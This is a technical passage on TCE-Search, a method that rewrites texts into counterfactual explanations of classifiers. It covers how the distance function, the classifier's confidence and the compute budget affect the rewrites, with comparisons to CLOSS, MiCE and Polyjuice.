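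The loop offers some protection against this. If the distant text in the middle is not itself a counterfactual, a run with a high w may pass through it, because distance matters little at that stage. TCE-Search keeps the best answer from all its runs, so a later run that takes a worse route cannot make the final answer worse.

With embedding distance, the search could also, in principle, extend texts forever without reaching a counterfactual, and only a time limit would stop it. Dechter and Pearl showed that this kind of search is certain to find a solution, if one exists, when the score grows without limit along every infinite path. They warned that bounded measures may not meet this condition. The number of word edits has no upper bound, because it keeps rising as a text grows. The embedding distance in the experiments never exceeds 1, even though insertion can lengthen a text indefinitely.

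TCE-Search also has no way to detect that its best answer is optimal. Hansen and Zhou's algorithm uses an admissible heuristic to discard every state that cannot lead to an improvement, so when no states remain, the best solution found must be optimal. TCE-Search has no such heuristic, and its published pseudocode does not pass the best answer so far to the next run. If distance is measured in word edits, it could at least discard any text that is no closer to the original than that answer, because a closer counterfactual can normally be reached through closer texts. With embedding distance, the same rule would cut off closer rewrites that can only be reached through a more distant text.

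### Why the answer is always valid

The search may run out of time before it finds a counterfactual, so only the default counterfactual guarantees that the user gets a text with the target label. This requires a collection with at least one text that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence. The collection doesn't have to be the classifier's training data. A very high confidence threshold can leave the user without a default, because there may be no text in the collection that exceeds it.

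To find the default, the search classifies every text in the collection once and measures its distance from the original. The Yelp data used in the 2022 experiments contained 84,459 reviews. For very large collections, Gilo and Markovitch suggest searching only a sample.

If the collection has a target-class text no longer than the original, the nearest default counterfactual is at most as many word edits from the original as the original has words, because one can replace words to match that text and delete any left over. For most texts, the nearest default is probably not much closer than that.

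Any method can offer this guarantee by keeping a fallback text, so it is not an advantage of search itself. In their 2022 comparison, Gilo and Markovitch did this for Polyjuice, a language model trained to rewrite sentences. When none of its ten rewrites received the desired label, they used the nearest training text instead.

### Long texts

Longer texts have more possible edits. A 200-word review has 599 possible blanks and deletions, while a 15-word sentence has 44. TCE-Search therefore works on longer texts one sentence at a time.

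The search first ranks the sentences by how much each one lowers the classifier's probability for the target class. It scores a sentence by removing it, running the classifier on the remaining text, and subtracting the full text's target probability from the result. Suppose a positive review has a target probability of 0.10 for "negative". Removing "the staff could not have been kinder" raises this to 0.35, so that sentence scores 0.25. Removing "parking is a nightmare" instead lowers it to 0.04, so that sentence scores −0.06 and goes to the end of the ranking. The ranking takes one classifier call per sentence and no calls to a language model.

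TCE-Search then searches for a counterfactual of the top sentence alone. It puts the result back into the review and checks whether the whole review now has the target label. If not, it moves to the next sentence. When the review gets the target label or no sentences remain, the outer loop halves w and continues.

This saves a lot of computation but misses some rewrites. In the published description, the check replaces only the current sentence and keeps the rest of the original text. A review that praises the food, the staff and the price in separate sentences may stay positive whichever one changes, and the user then gets the default counterfactual. The ranking has a similar weakness. If two sentences are each enough to make the classifier confident, removing either one changes little, so both score low.

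The 2022 version provides some evidence on length. Most of its experiments excluded texts of more than 200 words, which removed about 12 percent of the Yelp reviews. When Gilo and Markovitch repeated the Yelp experiment without the limit, the average distance rose from 0.127 to 0.13. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the average mostly reflects the shorter reviews. If those did as well as before, the long ones could have averaged up to about 0.19.

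The 2024 result for Yelp, also without a length limit and with the same budget, was much worse, at 0.426. Amazon reviews went from 0.243 to 0.398 and film plots from 0.189 to 0.269, while film review sentences, headlines and text messages hardly changed. The new insertion and deletion operators probably explain part of the worse results. With them, each extension of a long text uses more of the budget, so the search can make fewer extensions. Other details of the experiments may also have changed.

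### When the confidence is a poor guide

The heuristic works well if the target probability rises gradually as a text approaches the target class. Some classifiers do not behave like that.

A service that returns only labels gives no probability to use in the formula. Entering 1 for the target label and 0 for any other would make h equal 1 for every text that is not yet a counterfactual. At w = 1, all these texts would tie and the choice among them would be arbitrary. At any lower weight, they would differ only in distance, so the search would always extend the nearest text first, and halving w would make no difference. The search could still find a one-word counterfactual, and the default counterfactual would still be available, but nothing would guide the search towards rewrites that need several changes.

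An over-confident classifier has almost the same effect. Neural networks often give probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If an edit raises the target probability a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001, h falls only from 0.99998 to 0.998. In a ten-word review, an extra changed word adds 0.1 to the distance, which outweighs this drop at w = 0.5, so the search does not favor the edit.

The 2022 version dealt with this by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Gilo and Markovitch used T = 5 when they explained RoBERTa, a neural network trained on film reviews. With that setting, the two probabilities become 0.09 and 0.20, and h falls from 0.82 to 0.60. At w = 0.5, that drop offsets two changed words in a ten-word review.

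With two classes, scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so the labels stay the same, as do the texts that count as counterfactuals at τ = 0.5. Higher thresholds are harder to reach after scaling. At T = 5, a scaled probability of 0.9 corresponds to an unscaled one of about 0.99998, which few rewrites would reach. A user who wants a threshold of 0.9 should probably scale the probabilities in the heuristic but not in the goal test. Scaling works without access to the network's internals because the logarithms of the probabilities can replace the raw scores, but the probabilities need enough decimal places. If a service rounds to two, both probabilities in the example become 0.00 and their difference is lost.

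With more than two classes, the user names a target class and the search works as before. For users who do not care which other label the rewrite receives, Gilo and Markovitch suggested in 2022 treating the task as one class against all the rest. The 2022 experiments covered only two classes, and the 2024 paper added tests with three.

The heuristic uses only the target class's probability. This works when the threshold is at least 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability is always the predicted label. With three classes and a threshold of 0.3, however, a text with a target probability of 0.35 has h = 0 even if another class has 0.45 and is the predicted label. At w = 1, this text would tie with real counterfactuals, so the search could extend it even though a counterfactual was already on the list.

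### Results with different classifiers

Gilo and Markovitch compared the random forest, logistic regression and the support vector machine on Yelp reviews, film review sentences and film plots. The random forest suits the heuristic well. Its probability is an average over 1,000 decision trees, so it tends to change in small steps and seldom comes close to 0 or 1. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature and converts the sum into a probability. A support vector machine produces a signed distance from a dividing boundary, and converting that distance into a probability usually requires fitting a curve. The table gives the average number of word edits per word of the original text.

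| Dataset | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.111 |
| Genre (film plots) | 0.269 | 0.431 | 0.448 |

They call the performance across classifiers "consistent". That is fair in that the search ran on all three without any change, and the classifiers came out in the same order on SST, Genre and Yelp. It is too generous if it means that the rewrites were about equally close to the original texts. The support vector machine needed 26 percent more editing than the random forest on SST and 67 percent more on Genre, where logistic regression needed 60 percent more. On Genre, changing the classifier therefore mattered nearly as much as removing the word banks.

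These differences have two possible causes. The heuristic may guide the search less well on the other two classifiers, or their nearest counterfactuals may be farther away, in which case even a perfect search would return longer edits. The averages don't show how much each cause contributes, because nobody knows the nearest counterfactual for each text. If the gap between the classifiers shrank with a much larger search budget, at least part of the gap would come from the search.

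## How the distance function shapes the rewrite

The heuristic comes from the classifier, but the user chooses the distance function. In the first version of the method, in 2022, Gilo and Markovitch defined an explanation as a list of word edits and searched for the shortest list, because people find shorter explanations easier to follow. In 2024, they defined an explanation in terms of the rewritten text instead and let the user supply any function that takes two texts and returns a number, reasoning that users' needs differ.

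### Three distances

Gilo and Markovitch tested three distances. In the formulas, x is the original, x′ is the rewrite and |x| is the number of words in the original. The distance in most of their experiments counts word edits:

d(x, x′) = Lev(x, x′) / |x|

Lev, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. It ignores meaning, so replacing "dull" with "boring" counts as much as replacing it with "entertaining".

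The embedding distance compares meaning, at least roughly:

d(x, x′) = (1 − cos(enc(x), enc(x′))) / 2

Here enc is a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers. Gilo and Markovitch used a small one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so halving 1 − cosine keeps d between 0 and 1. This distance ignores how many words changed, so a complete paraphrase can be very close to the original.

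The tree distance compares grammar:

d(x, x′) = Tree(x, x′) / |x|

A parser turns each sentence into a tree that shows its grammatical structure. The tree distance between two sentences is the smallest number of nodes one must add, remove or relabel to turn one tree into the other. Zhang and Shasha published an algorithm for computing it in 1989. For texts of several sentences, Gilo and Markovitch add up the sentence distances. The tree distance ignores meaning, and with some kinds of tree it also ignores the words.

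In the seven-word review "this beautifully animated epic is never dull", replacing "dull" with "entertaining" and deleting "never" are one word edit each. Both have a distance of 1/7, or 0.14, so a search that counts word edits ranks them equally. Their embedding distances will almost always differ. If the cosine similarity to the original were 0.90 for the replacement and 0.94 for the deletion, the distances would be 0.05 and 0.03, and a search that uses embedding distance would rank the deletion first.

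### Which tree?

The kind of tree determines whether the tree distance separates the two changes, but Gilo and Markovitch do not say which kind they used. A constituency tree groups words into labeled phrases, such as noun phrases, while a dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020), an earlier method, used constituency trees, and *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) adopted its measure. Constituency trees are therefore the most likely choice for TCE-Search too.

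The table gives the distance of each change for four kinds of tree. These distances hold if the parser treats "entertaining" as an adjective and "never" as a separate adverb phrase.

| Tree | "dull" becomes "entertaining" | "never" disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Constituency, with the words | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| Constituency, grammatical labels only | 0 | 2/7 |
| Dependency, with the words | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Dependency, grammatical relations only | 0 | 1/7 |

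The deletion costs more in a constituency tree because the word's tag and its phrase label disappear along with the word.

The published averages suggest that Gilo and Markovitch's constituency trees held only grammatical labels, not words. If the trees had included words, every word edit would have taken at least one tree operation, so the tree distance could not have been smaller than the word-edit distance. But when they picked the nearest of ten Polyjuice rewrites for each one-sentence Yelp review, with the nearest training text as a fallback, the average was 0.542 by tree distance and 0.692 by word edits.

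If so, the tree distance allows extensive rewriting. "That poorly written book is always awful" has the same structure as the review of the animated epic, so its distance is 0 although six of the seven words are different. This is likely to matter because the word banks swap words of the same part of speech, and many such swaps would not change the distance. Among rewrites with the same structure, the search would not favor changing one word over changing five. A user could break these ties by adding a small multiple of the word-edit distance.

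Software settings also affect tree edit distance. PyPI's *Tree edit distance using the Zhang Shasha algorithm* describes a Python package that lets the user choose each node's label and how to compare labels. According to Henderson's documentation, *Zhang-Shasha*, the package can check whether two labels are equal or, with an optional module, count the character edits between them. With the second method, replacing "dull" with "entertaining" adds 12 to the distance instead of 1, because the words share no letters. Anyone who reports a tree distance should state these choices along with the parser.

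### How embeddings treat opposites and negation

Word embeddings place opposites close together because opposites occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that researchers have found the same limitation in newer transformer models.

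Encoders can also place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 1, used a tool to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether ten encoders placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. The negation was closer in 52 percent of cases when people had rated the pair between 0.6 and 0.8, roughly equivalent, and in about 23 percent when they had rated it above 0.8. For example, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" have a human rating of 0.96, but eight of nine encoders placed the original closer to its negation, and the ninth had a tie.

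A single "not" changes the embedding of a long sentence even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports an example using a sentence of about forty words on grant funding. The negated version had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 for a version with "very well" added.

The encoder in TCE-Search was not one of Cao's ten, but it probably behaves similarly, since two of them come from the same software library. Encoders do capture negation to some extent. When Wu and colleagues used one to compare changes to short phrases, the change from "great" to "not great" was larger than the change from "kids" to "children".

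A search that minimises embedding distance can therefore change a verdict by inserting "not" or swapping in an opposite, which adds little distance, while changing the topic probably adds more. In sentiment analysis this is often what a user wants, since the rewrite is about the same film and reaches the opposite conclusion. But a small embedding distance does not guarantee a similar meaning. If the manager of the video game shop asks for rewrites that stay close to the original in meaning, she may get "then you'll not like halo 4", which means the opposite.

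The effect should reverse for a topic classifier, because the rewrite has to change the topic, but the averages don't confirm this. With embedding distance on one-sentence texts, TCE-Search scored 0.027 on business and sports news, which is between its scores on two sentiment tasks, 0.009 on film reviews and 0.050 on video game reviews. Differences between the datasets, such as how easily the classifier's label changes, may hide any effect of the encoder.

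A user who wants negation to count as a large change can replace the encoder. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) fine-tuned one on sentences with negations and published it as NegMPNet. Cao instead left his encoders unchanged and gave more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate a negation from a paraphrase. One could first test an encoder on the sentence pairs in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023), which match 1,000 Reddit comments with versions that contain a synonym, an antonym, a typo, a random word or a negation.

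An encoder that is more sensitive to negation makes the search harder, though, because it increases the penalty on any route that passes through a text with the opposite meaning, such as the route from "the food was good" to "the food was not bad".

### Putting the distance on the right scale

A user-supplied distance has to work on every candidate, including half-finished texts with grammatical mistakes. It also has to be fast, because the search computes it for thousands of texts. Human ratings would meet neither requirement. The published budget counts only calls to the language models, so it leaves out the time an encoder or parser takes to compute the distance.

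The distance also has to be on a scale comparable to the heuristic's, which runs from 0 to 1, because the score adds the two numbers. The formal definition does not require this. In the earlier example of a ten-word review, candidate A has one changed word and h = 0.4, and candidate B has three changed words and h = 0.1. The table shows the heuristic weight at which the search switches from extending B first to extending A first. The embedding distances are invented.

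| Distance | Candidate A | Candidate B | Order switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits per word | 0.1 | 0.3 | w = 0.40 |
| Raw word edits | 1 | 3 | w = 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.03 | 0.05 | w = 0.06 |

With raw counts, the switch comes where (1 − w) · 1 + w · 0.4 equals (1 − w) · 3 + w · 0.1, which gives w = 2/2.3, or about 0.87. TCE-Search never uses a weight near that value, because it starts at 1 and goes straight to 0.5. At w = 0.5 an extra changed word adds 0.5 to the score, and the largest possible fall in h, from 1 to 0, takes off only 0.5. After a first run that leaves out distance, every later run would therefore almost always extend texts with fewer changes first, whatever the classifier's output for the others.

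Dividing raw counts by the length of the text keeps the loop from skipping the weights at which the search balances both terms. Multiplying a distance by a constant c has the same effect as dividing w / (1 − w) by c. For a ten-word review, raw counts are ten times the normalised ones, so a run at w = 0.5 with raw counts behaves like a run at w = 0.09 with normalised ones. The loop would skip the weights in between, and for a 200-word text the jump would be much larger.

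The embedding distance has the opposite problem, because its values tend to be small. *Neural Embeddings for Text* (2022) reports average cosines for TCE-Search's encoder on two collections of sentence pairs. In the first, the average was 0.84 (a distance of 0.08) for pairs that people considered similar and 0.37 (a distance of 0.32) for pairs they considered different. In the second, the averages were 0.83 (0.09) and 0.71 (0.15). A rewrite that changes one or two words will usually be even closer to the original.

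With the invented values in the table, the search prefers B in its first four runs, ties in the fifth and prefers A only from the sixth. So a distance that is too small mostly just slows the search, because the loop keeps halving w until it is low enough. A distance that is too large spoils every run after the first. A user can also rescale the distance. In the example, multiplying the embedding distance by 10 moves the switch to w = 0.4, the same value as for normalised word edits.

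The choice of divisor can also affect which rewrite ranks as closest. TCE-Search divides by the length of the original, which is the same for all rewrites of a text and so doesn't affect their order, but the distance can exceed 1. For example, turning five words into fifteen takes at least ten insertions, a distance of at least 2. Kalyvas and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text, which keeps the distance at or below 1 but slightly favours longer rewrites. In a seven-word review, replacing a word adds 1/7 to the distance, while inserting one adds 1/8.

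Units also matter for some of the gradient-based methods that Wang and colleagues survey, because the right λ in those methods' versions of the 2017 formula depends on the scale of the distance.

### What a new distance leaves unchanged

In TCE-Search, the distance function sets g, and it determines which training text becomes the default counterfactual and whether a new result replaces the best one so far. Changing it leaves the operators, the plausibility filter and the heuristic the same. The operators still produce the same candidates from any given text, but the search considers them in a different order.

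Users can change the distance without retraining anything, but the nearest text under the new distance may be one that the operators can hardly build. Suppose a user chooses a distance that compares only which words two texts contain. "The service was friendly but slow" is then at distance 0 from "the service was slow but friendly", but the first reads more like a complaint, and a classifier that takes word order into account might well label the two differently. TCE-Search has no operator that moves words, so to get from one to the other it would have to go through something like "the service was friendly but friendly". The masked model would have to suggest a repeated word, and the filter would have to let the result through.

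Polyjuice has such moves because Wu and colleagues trained it on eight types of change, including swapping phrases and restructuring a sentence, for example from passive to active. In TCE-Search, a user who picks an unusual distance function may have to add a matching operator. An operator that exchanges two words would produce "the friendly but slow service" in a single step.

### Distances that follow the data

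Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* that the distance should depend on the data as well as the two examples being compared. In the standard formula, a counterfactual is any point near the original that gets the desired output. They show that this amounts to assuming counterfactuals scatter around the original, whether or not real data exist there. Their alternative treats the original and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same data.

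For data with a bell-shaped distribution, this leads to a distance of the form

d(x, x′) = (x′ − m)ᵀ Λ (x′ − m), where m = (1 − α) · μ + α · x

Here μ is the average of the data, Λ is the inverse of the matrix that describes how the features vary together, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because of Λ, a change counts as smaller if it follows the pattern of the data. For people's measurements, a rise in both height and weight counts as a smaller change than the same rise in weight alone. The distance is measured from m, a point on the line between the original and the average. When α is near 1, m is close to the original, and as α falls, m moves towards the average.

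They put this distance into four existing methods and ran each on four tabular datasets, such as income and credit records. For each counterfactual, they measured the share of its five nearest neighbours in the data that had the desired label. This share rose in all 16 combinations of method and dataset. In 15 of the 16, the counterfactuals were also farther from the original in straight-line distance, usually by a modest amount. The experiments show that the idea can work, but they covered only tables and images, so they don't show that it would improve rewritten reviews.

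One could try this distance on text by estimating μ and Λ from the embeddings of the training texts. Oddly, the original would no longer be at distance 0 from itself. With a low α, the search would favour reviews that resemble the average review, and such a rewrite may reveal little about the original text.

TCE-Search uses its plausibility filter to check how natural a text is, so the distance compares only texts that have passed. This separation makes it easier to see why the search chose a rewrite, and a user can tighten the filter without changing the distance. The drawback is that the filter only accepts or rejects, so a candidate with a loss ratio of 1.45 is treated the same as one with 1.0. A distance that included the ratio would favour the more natural text.

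### Whether people see the same small change

People's preferences among counterfactuals may not match any of these distances, which measure only closeness to the original. Wu and colleagues cite research by Kahneman and Tversky, who found in 1981 that people strongly favour counterfactuals close to what happened but also prefer ones that could easily have happened.

In a survey by Williams and colleagues, people did not consistently prefer explanations with fewer or smaller changes. Participants saw two explanations at a time and chose the more satisfying one. In 430 comparisons on a credit dataset, 28 answers cited more detail as the reason for the choice and only 2 cited fewer changes. In 573 comparisons on an income dataset, the split was at least 40 to 8. But on lung cancer data, participants significantly preferred a method that makes small changes to one that picks counterfactuals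 from the real data. The explanations in the survey were lists of features, and readers may tolerate extra changes less in a sentence.

More recent evidence on texts comes mostly from related tasks. In speech recognition, *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) compared several measures of transcription error with human judgements. When the judges were unanimous, a semantic distance matched them in 88.8 percent of cases, the character error rate in 74.8 percent, and the word error rate, which is based on the same word edits as TCE-Search's main distance, in 62.5 percent. With 70 percent agreement among the judges, the figures were lower but the order was the same. This supports using embeddings where the aim is to preserve what someone said, but it applies less well to counterfactuals, where part of the meaning is supposed to change.

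*MindCopilot* (2026) supports a similar view of edit counts with case studies of people revising text written with a language model. Correcting a wrong temperature changes only a few characters, so the edit distance is tiny, but a person has to check the fact first. The paper proposes a measure that gives such corrections more weight. The case studies show that mismatches between edit distance and effort occur, but not how often.

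The choice of distance matters less when several distances agree. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much 1,123 correct repairs of faulty code changed beyond what was necessary. The ranking by Levenshtein distance correlated at 0.91 with each of the rankings by changed lines and by syntax trees, and all three put the models in the same order. However, code has a strict grammar, and every repair was correct. Agreement is probably weaker in ordinary language, where adding "not" to a sentence is one word edit but reverses its meaning. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, concludes that the choice of distance significantly affects the results for counterfactuals. It also separates sparsity, the number of features that change, from proximity, the extent of the change. Word-edit distance is closer to sparsity, and embedding distance is closer to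 proximity.

Kalyvas and colleagues say that no single distance captures how similar two texts are. They report normalised edit distance, embedding similarity, and the share of a rewrite's edits that fall inside passages people had marked as evidence for the correct label. Among the models they tested, larger ones scored much higher on the third measure (a correlation of 0.78 with size), although their rewrites were hardly closer to the originals. A rewrite can therefore be as close to the original as another and still change words that people consider irrelevant.

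That is not always a fault, because if a classifier reacts to an irrelevant word, a faithful counterfactual should change that word. When Kalyvas and colleagues told their models to identify the important words before editing, the edits became smaller and matched the human evidence better, but they flipped the label less often. A distance that rewarded edits to human-marked evidence would have a similar bias in TCE-Search. The rewrites would still be valid, because the classifier checks each one, but the search would tend to pass over edits that expose the classifier's mistakes.

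## What a compute budget buys

After choosing a distance, the user must decide how long TCE-Search may run. The default counterfactual is valid from the start, so extra time can only bring the answer closer to the original.

### Why the unit is a model call

Researchers commonly measure a search by the number of states it extends. Gilo and Markovitch found that this number poorly predicts running time when the states are texts, because a long text takes much longer to extend than a short one, and a text with stored results takes almost no time. They instead count "expensive calls", the requests to either language model whose answers the program has not stored yet, because these take up nearly all of the running time.

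The stored answers do not depend on the distance function or the classifier. If the analyst at the video game shop switches from word edits to embedding distance and explains the same review again, the new search could reuse all of them, as long as her program keeps them between searches.

### The price of one extension

We can roughly estimate how quickly the calls add up by assuming a 20-word sentence, three suggestions from the masked model for each blank, and six words that each have ten alternatives in the word banks.

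| Step | Expensive calls |
|---|---|
| Fill 20 blanks for replacement and 19 for insertion | 39 |
| Check the 117 candidates from those blanks | 117 |
| Check the 20 candidates from deletion | 20 |
| Check the 60 candidates from the word banks | 60 |
| Total | 236 |

The true number will vary. For example, the masked model often suggests the word that stood in the blank to begin with, and that candidate needs no new check. For a text of n words, of which the banks can replace m, the same assumptions give

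9n − 4 + 10m

calls. The standard budget of 2,000 calls pays for eight extensions of the 20-word sentence. A 100-word review with 30 replaceable words would need almost 1,200 calls for a single extension, which is a good reason to work on longer texts one sentence at a time.

The first of the eight extensions already produces every one-word change that the operators allow. If one of these changes flips the label and distance counts word edits, further search can't find a closer rewrite. More model calls therefore help only with texts that need at least two changes.

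### How the answers improve with the budget

In 2022, Gilo and Markovitch ran the earlier version of the method with budgets from 100 to 2,000 calls. With a random forest as the classifier and all operators switched on, the average distance on film review sentences (SST) was 0.656 word edits per word at 100 calls, 0.090 at 500 and 0.086 at 2,000. For 20-word sentences, going from 500 to 2,000 calls removes about one word edit in every twelve sentences. On film plots, which are longer, the distance fell from 0.813 at 100 calls to 0.189 at 2,000.

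The word banks made the results worse at the smallest budget. With mask filling alone, the distance on SST was 0.333 at 100 calls, about half the full method's distance. At 2,000 calls it was 0.194, more than twice the full method's.

The number of calls an extension needs probably explains the reversal. The 2022 version only replaced words, so under the same assumptions one extension for a 20-word sentence needed about 80 calls with mask filling alone and about 140 with the banks. A budget of 100 calls was enough to finish an extension with mask filling alone, but with the banks the search must often have run out of calls during its first extension and returned the default counterfactual.

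The results followed a similar pattern when Gilo and Markovitch repeated the experiment on the four sentiment datasets with RoBERTa-LARGE, a very different classifier. The table gives the full method's average word edits per word.

| Dataset | 100 calls | 500 calls | 1,000 calls | 2,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.663 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Airline (tweets about airlines) | 0.711 | 0.266 | 0.262 | 0.260 |
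| Amazon (video game reviews) | 0.625 | 0.312 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.802 | 0.475 | 0.325 | 0.256 |

At 100 calls, the distance on SST is almost the same as with the random forest (0.663 and 0.656), but at 2,000 calls the distances for the two classifiers differ much more (0.150 and 0.086). This would be expected if most of the counterfactuals returned at 100 calls were defaults, which depend on the classifier only through the labels it gives to the training texts.

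An unfinished extension can still be useful. The search queries the classifier about every candidate that passes the filter, so it can identify a counterfactual immediately. However, a weighted A* run ends only when it takes a counterfactual off its list, which cannot happen until the extension is complete. Recording each counterfactual as soon as it appears would probably give much better results at 100 calls.

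On three of the four datasets, going beyond 500 calls helped little. The exception was Yelp, which had the longest texts. Its curve fell 21 percent from 1,000 to 2,000 calls and might have kept falling.

A curve can be flat even if the search has missed the nearest counterfactuals. Each extension takes 140 calls, so 2,000 calls allow about 14 extensions, but a two-word rewrite of the 20-word sentence could start from any of around 120 one-word changes.

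Extending the 20-word sentence takes about 236 calls in the 2024 version, which allows insertions and deletions, instead of 140. The 2024 version therefore needs about 850 calls to extend as many texts as the 2022 version did with 500. Insertion and deletion can also reach rewrites that replacement cannot, so the two versions might not find equally close answers with the same number of extensions.

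### From calls to seconds

Gilo and Markovitch repeated the 2022 Yelp experiment with a budget in seconds instead of calls, using one desktop processor, an Intel i7-5930K. They describe the results as consistent with those for calls, which supports using calls as a stand-in for time on one dataset and one machine. They published the results as a curve and did not give a rate of calls per second, so users have to measure that rate on their own computers.

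The time 2,000 calls take depends on the length of the texts, since a plausibility check on a 200-word review takes more work than one on a headline. It also depends on the hardware, because a graphics processor can handle many texts at once. In the example, all 39 blanks can go through the masked model together, and all 197 candidates can then go through the filter together, which takes far less time than 236 separate calls.

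### What other methods count

Other researchers measure cost in other units, and each unit leaves something out.

| Method | Unit | Amount per text | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE-Search | Uncached language-model calls | 2,000 (standard budget) | Classifier queries, fine-tuning |
| CLOSS | Classifier queries | 424 to 558 on average | Language-model work |
| Adversarial methods compared with CLOSS | Classifier queries | 27 to 575 on average | Language-model work |
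| MiCE, as estimated by Gilo and Markovitch | Model calls | About 1,080 | Training the editor |
| MiCE, as timed by Ross and colleagues | Seconds | About 15 for a film review | Training the editor |
| Polyjuice and Tailor (trained rewriters) | Passes through the generator | 1 per rewrite | Training, failed rewrites |

The figures for CLOSS come from *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021). CLOSS collects 30 possible replacements for each position, then estimates how much each would help in combination with others by trying random combinations and comparing the classifier's output with and without it. This approximates the replacement's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what one player adds to a team. By default, these trials take 300 queries whatever the length of the text, which is more than half of the total. The rest go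 to the search that assembles the final rewrite.

Those 300 queries for the estimates are worthwhile. When Pope and Fern left out the estimates and widened the search beam instead, the search failed more often, even when it used more queries. On long film reviews, more precise estimates lowered the total number of queries because the search finished sooner.

CLOSS has no default counterfactual to return when its search fails, so extra compute lowers its failure rate. With RoBERTa on short film reviews, it failed on 4.2 percent of texts. Raising the beam width from 15 to 100 cut this to 0.9 percent, and collecting 300 replacements per position instead of 30 cut it to 0.4 percent. The larger set of replacements needs about ten times as many queries for the estimates, which is a lot for flipping about 4 more texts in 100.

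The two available figures for MiCE, the gradient-guided editor by Ross and colleagues, are hard to reconcile with each other or with TCE-Search's budget. Gilo and Markovitch estimate 1,080 calls, which assumes three full rounds of editing that each produce 180 rewrites and run the classifier on every one. But the first round is only a third as large, so MiCE makes at most 840 calls, and it stops as soon as a rewrite flips the label. Half of those calls are classifier queries, which TCE-Search's budget does not include, so MiCE makes at most 420 calls that produce text.

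That comparison is unfair to TCE-Search in turn, because a MiCE rewrite takes far more than one step. The model writes its replacements one word piece at a time and may replace up to 55 percent of the text, or over a hundred pieces in a 230-piece review. Each call in TCE-Search reads the text once and returns either a loss or suggestions for filling a blank.

Running times in seconds depend on the hardware and the texts. In *Let the CAT out of the bag*, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021) timed their own word-by-word editor, CAT, against two others on the same GPU. The averages over ten explanations, "normalized by the input length", were 1.17 seconds for MiCE, 2.37 for CAT and 10.69 for Generate Your Counterfactuals. If that means seconds per word, MiCE would need about four and a half minutes for a 230-word review, not the 15 seconds measured separately. The two measurements could still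 agree if the timed texts were about 13 words long, because the number of rewrites MiCE tries does not grow with the length of the text. The ranking of the three methods is more trustworthy than the times themselves, but it leaves out the time needed to train MiCE's editor.

### The queries that nobody counted

Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 paper on the method reports how many times the search queried the classifier. The number hardly matters for a random forest running on the same computer, but it matters a great deal when the classifier belongs to someone else, who may charge for each query or limit the number per minute. A search that needs only the classifier's outputs is meant for that situation.

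One extension needs up to 197 classifier queries, one for each candidate that passes the plausibility filter, so a full budget of 2,000 expensive calls could include almost 1,700 classifier queries. The real number is lower because the filter rejects some candidates first. Gilo and Markovitch mention storing the outputs of the language models but not those of the classifier. A program that does not store the classifier's outputs would repeat the same queries in every run.

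The default counterfactual adds one query for every text in the collection. With a limit of 60 queries a minute, labelling all the Yelp reviews would take almost a day, but the analyst would have to do it only once because she can reuse the labels for every review she explains.

Classifier queries can also take up most of the running time on the user's own machine. RoBERTa-LARGE is a much bigger network than DistilBERT or the basic GPT-2, so a query to it probably takes longer than a call to either. When RoBERTa-LARGE is the classifier, the language models can hardly account for 95 percent of the running time unless the filter rejects most candidates.

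Reporting language model calls, classifier queries and running time separately avoids this problem. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) reports all three for a method that asks a large language model to propose changes to tabular data such as loan applications. Each search made 30 calls to the language model and an average of 127 classifier queries, and took 232 seconds. DiCE, an older method without a language model, used 10,000 classifier queries and took about one second. Someone who pays for each classifier query would prefer the language model method, though DiCE would probably suit someone with a free local classifier better. Tabei explicitly does not treat the two budgets as equal.

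The same experiments show that the time a call takes can vary. When Tabei asked for five proposals per call instead of one, the number of calls stayed at 30, but the time per search rose from 58.5 to 232.2 seconds. The average number of different counterfactuals rose from 7 to 75.

Large commercial models lead to even smaller budgets. *LIME-LLM* (2026) explains a classifier through rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only 20 per text to save money and time.

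### Choosing a budget

In an interactive session, the analyst can watch the best answer improve and stop when she is satisfied. For single sentences, the 2022 results suggest that most of the improvement comes within 500 calls, equivalent to roughly 850 calls in the 2024 version. At 50 calls a second, those 850 calls would take about 17 seconds. For reviews of several sentences, 500 calls are too few. On Yelp, the rewrites at that budget still changed almost half as many words as the review contained.

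If she can make only about 100 calls, she should switch off the word banks, insertion and deletion. Mask filling by replacement then takes about 80 calls for a 20-word sentence, so the search can complete one extension. As a rule, the budget should cover several extensions of the text, and the formula above gives a rough estimate of the calls needed.

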